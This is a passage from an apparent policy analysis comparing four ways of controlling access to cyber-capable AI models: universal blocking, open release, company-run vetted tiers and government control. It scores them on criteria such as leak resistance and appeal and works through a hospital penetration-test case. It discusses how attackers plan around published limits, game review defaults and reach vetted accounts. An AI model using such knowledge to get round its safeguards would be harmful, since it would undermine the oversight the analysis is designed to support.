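break-ins prevented × cost of a break-in > chance of a leak × cost of a leak

Suppose access would prevent one $2 million break-in at a hospital every ten years, a benefit of $200,000 a year. If the hospital has a 1% chance of leaking its access each year, admitting it makes sense as long as a leak would cost less than $20 million. Faster detection limits the damage from a leak, so a developer that detects leaks within an hour can admit more hospitals than one that takes two weeks. The same hospital might not qualify for access to a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

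Reaching hospitals through security companies reduces the number of direct users, but each company becomes a more valuable target with every client it adds.

#### Published rules and ease of evasion

A detailed rulebook helps honest users predict what a developer will allow, but it also helps attackers plan around the limits. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a rule but kept its assessment methods secret. A developer could likewise publish its categories, error rates and entry requirements while keeping its classifier's scoring private.

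Some entry requirements are safer to publish than others. An impostor could register a company and wait a year, but would find it harder to get listed in a certification body's own directory. Anthropic's preference for evidence it can check independently is therefore sensible, even if it slows down new firms.

#### Monitoring and confidentiality

Some customers want no records kept, but misuse is harder to investigate without them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's permissive models may come with limits on the option to keep no data, especially on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user.

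Both companies are looking for a compromise. Anthropic is working on storage that customers control. OpenAI requires projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing. Customers should still ask who can open their records and what kind of alert would allow someone to do so.

#### Speed and due process

In an emergency, officials may have to act before they can prove their case. De Mooy suggests a maximum review period, after which the model would be released unless the government cited a legal authority and gave reasons for further delay.

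The same default would be dangerous for vetting users. If a developer automatically admitted everyone whose review ran late, an attacker could get in by submitting a confusing application. Provisional access to a lower tier is safer, and Anthropic already gives it to applicants who qualify while it reviews the rest of their application. A developer could also suspend a suspicious account immediately but promise its owner a decision within, say, 48 hours.

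### Four policies compared

The table shows how four policies score for a model more capable than any that attackers can download. A policy scores 0 if it fails a criterion, 1 if it partly meets it, and 2 if it largely meets it. "Blocking for everyone" means one set of limits with no exemptions, like those on the public version of Fable 5. "State-controlled access" means US practice since June 2026, not the best system a government could design.

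| Criterion | Blocking for everyone | Open release | Company-run tiers | State-controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | 1: limits can vary by activity, but not by user | 0: attackers get the full uplift | 2: limits vary by capability and user | 0: weaker models could match the results behind the June order |
| Both errors | 1: partial figures | 0: nobody can monitor private use | 1: partial figures | 0: no published evaluation |
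| Reach | 1: everyone gets routine help only | 2: anyone with the skill and hardware can use it | 1: thousands of users, but little data on small organizations | 0: just over 100 organizations at first |
| Leak resistance | 2: no special accounts to steal | 0: attackers don't need a leak | 1: outsiders reached Mythos Preview | 1: fewer users, but no public record |
| Notice | 2: visible fallback | 2: no remote blocking | 2: visible messages | 0: customers lost Fable 5 without warning |
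| Appeal | 0: no exemptions to request | 2: no access decision to appeal | 0: reapplication only | 1: courts, but no short deadline |
| Consistency | 0: refusal rates differ widely | 0: users can remove safeguards | 1: similar tiers, different entry rules | 1: power over all US developers, used against one |
| Confidentiality | 1: developer may keep records | 2: users can keep data on their own machines | 1: retention with some exemptions | Unknown, counted as 1 |
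| Review | 1: frequent changes, no fixed dates | 0: no way to recall the model | 1: frequent changes, no fixed dates | 1: order lifted after 18 days, no published trigger |
| Accountability | 0: company decides | 0: company decides irreversibly | 0: company decides | 1: elected government, secret criteria |
| **Total** | **9** | **8** | **10** | **6** |

Company-run tiers score highest, but their one-point lead means little because another evaluator could reasonably change several scores. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also favors verified access with monitoring. It argues from incentives rather than measured results that a closed model's benefits are narrow and depend on the vendor's private choices, while a widely available model may make attacks cheaper.

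Four of open release's eight points are for notice and appeal, and it gets them only because no company can turn its users away. Anyone who thinks those criteria are irrelevant to an open-weight model should give it a much lower total.

State control scores low because of how the US government has used its power. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make a stronger case for a government role, partly because agencies are responsible for repairing the government's own software. They want the government to expand the companies' programs rather than replace them.

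Several scores are based on little evidence. Nobody has compared how many intrusions happen under the different policies, which would be the most useful measurement. Companies do not publish how often vetted accounts leak, so the score of 1 for company-run tiers relies heavily on one known breach. What the government would do with the confidential data of users it approved is also unclear, but changing that score to 0 or 2 would still leave state control last when all criteria are weighted equally.

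### A two-person firm and a regional hospital

Suppose a regional hospital learns on Monday that attackers are targeting its brand of appointment software. It hires a two-person firm to find out whether someone could get from the booking website to the patient records. The hospital has to decide by Friday whether to take the site offline. The testers have written permission and want an AI model to help them attempt the break-in.

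#### Getting access in time

Fable 5.2 is available immediately but blocks penetration testing. The block is proportionate only if the attack needs a skill that no downloadable model has. In that case, it may be protecting other hospitals that use the same software.

Through Anthropic's program, the firm could expect a decision on Defense Access in two days, but that tier excludes penetration testing. Even confirming flaws for a client would need a separate approval, which takes about a week:

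2 days + 7 days = 9 days

Red Team Access would cover the test, but reviews currently take more than two weeks. If the firm has no industry credential, both partners would also have to be certified testers.

The firm could also apply for Daybreak Red as an organization, but OpenAI gives no target for completing the review. The programs therefore don't reach this firm this week, though it could eventually qualify for both. Consistency is also poor, because the partners have to prepare two different applications and could get two different answers.

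#### Using the access

The risk of leaks is modest with only two users, but nobody monitors the firm's laptops at night. Anthropic's requirements for company-controlled devices and background checks address part of that risk, at some cost to a small business.

If a safeguard stops a request, the testers should see a message and can switch tools the same day. They cannot estimate how often this will happen, because neither company publishes error rates for penetration testers. An appeal would help only if it produced an answer before Friday. Anthropic's seven-day wait to reapply is too long for that, and OpenAI does not promise an answer by any deadline.

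Confidentiality may be the hardest criterion to meet. Anthropic's exemption from data retention covers only internal use, so the company would keep records of work done for the hospital. The hospital would have to agree to that, and the testers should keep patient records out of their prompts.

The firm cannot tell when these limits might loosen, because no review date has been published. The hospital's managers are accountable to its patients and board for a break-in, but they have no say over a company's decision to reject their testers.

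#### What the firm can do by Friday

The firm's best option is to run an open-weight model on its own hardware, alongside conventional testing tools, while it applies to both programs for future work. If the partners have never set up such a model, they may have to rely on the conventional tools. For this case alone, open release is the best policy. Blocking everyone would deny the firm help with the test, approval through company tiers would probably come too late, and a government list of about 100 organizations would be unlikely to include the firm.

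The gang attacking the booking software can also use the same open-weight model, though, so one sympathetic case isn't enough to decide the policy. A faster company program could serve the hospital without helping the gang, for example by granting access until Friday night, limited to addresses that the hospital confirms.

If the testers get in and no patch is available in time, the hospital could disconnect the booking site from the records and take appointments by phone.

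### How the ranking changes with the weights

Readers can apply their own priorities by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. Someone worried about rare disasters might triple the weights for leak resistance and review, since a dangerous ability should not leak and limits may need to be tightened quickly. Someone worried about daily intrusions might instead triple the weights for reach and confidentiality, because these let more defenders use a model on real incidents.

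| Weights | Blocking for everyone | Open release | Company-run tiers | State-controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 9 | 8 | **10** | 6 |
| Rare disasters: leak resistance and review × 3 | **15** | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Daily intrusions: reach and confidentiality × 3 | 13 | **16** | 14 | 8 |
| Daily intrusions, with proportion also × 3 | 15 | 16 | **18** | 8 |

Once leak resistance and review count more than twice as much as the other criteria, company tiers fall behind blocking for everyone for a reader who fears disasters, and behind open release for a reader who fears intrusions.

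The second reader should be careful about that result, because attackers also benefit from open release. A reader who wants fewer intrusions has reason to give proportion extra weight too, which puts tiers first. But if attackers can already download an equally good model, open release gives them little more, and its score for proportion rises from 0 to 2. Open release would then rank first under both sets of weights for daily intrusions, with 18 and 22 points.

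Reforms could change the ranking as much as the weights do. If companies published both error rates and offered real appeals, tiers would gain three points and lead under all four sets of weights, provided the other policies did not change. A government that adopted De Mooy's proposals could score 2 for notice, appeal, consistency, review and accountability. State control would then reach 12 points with equal weights and 18 for the reader who fears disasters, one more than the reformed company tiers. Nobody has run such a system, so those points depend on officials following the published rules in an emergency.
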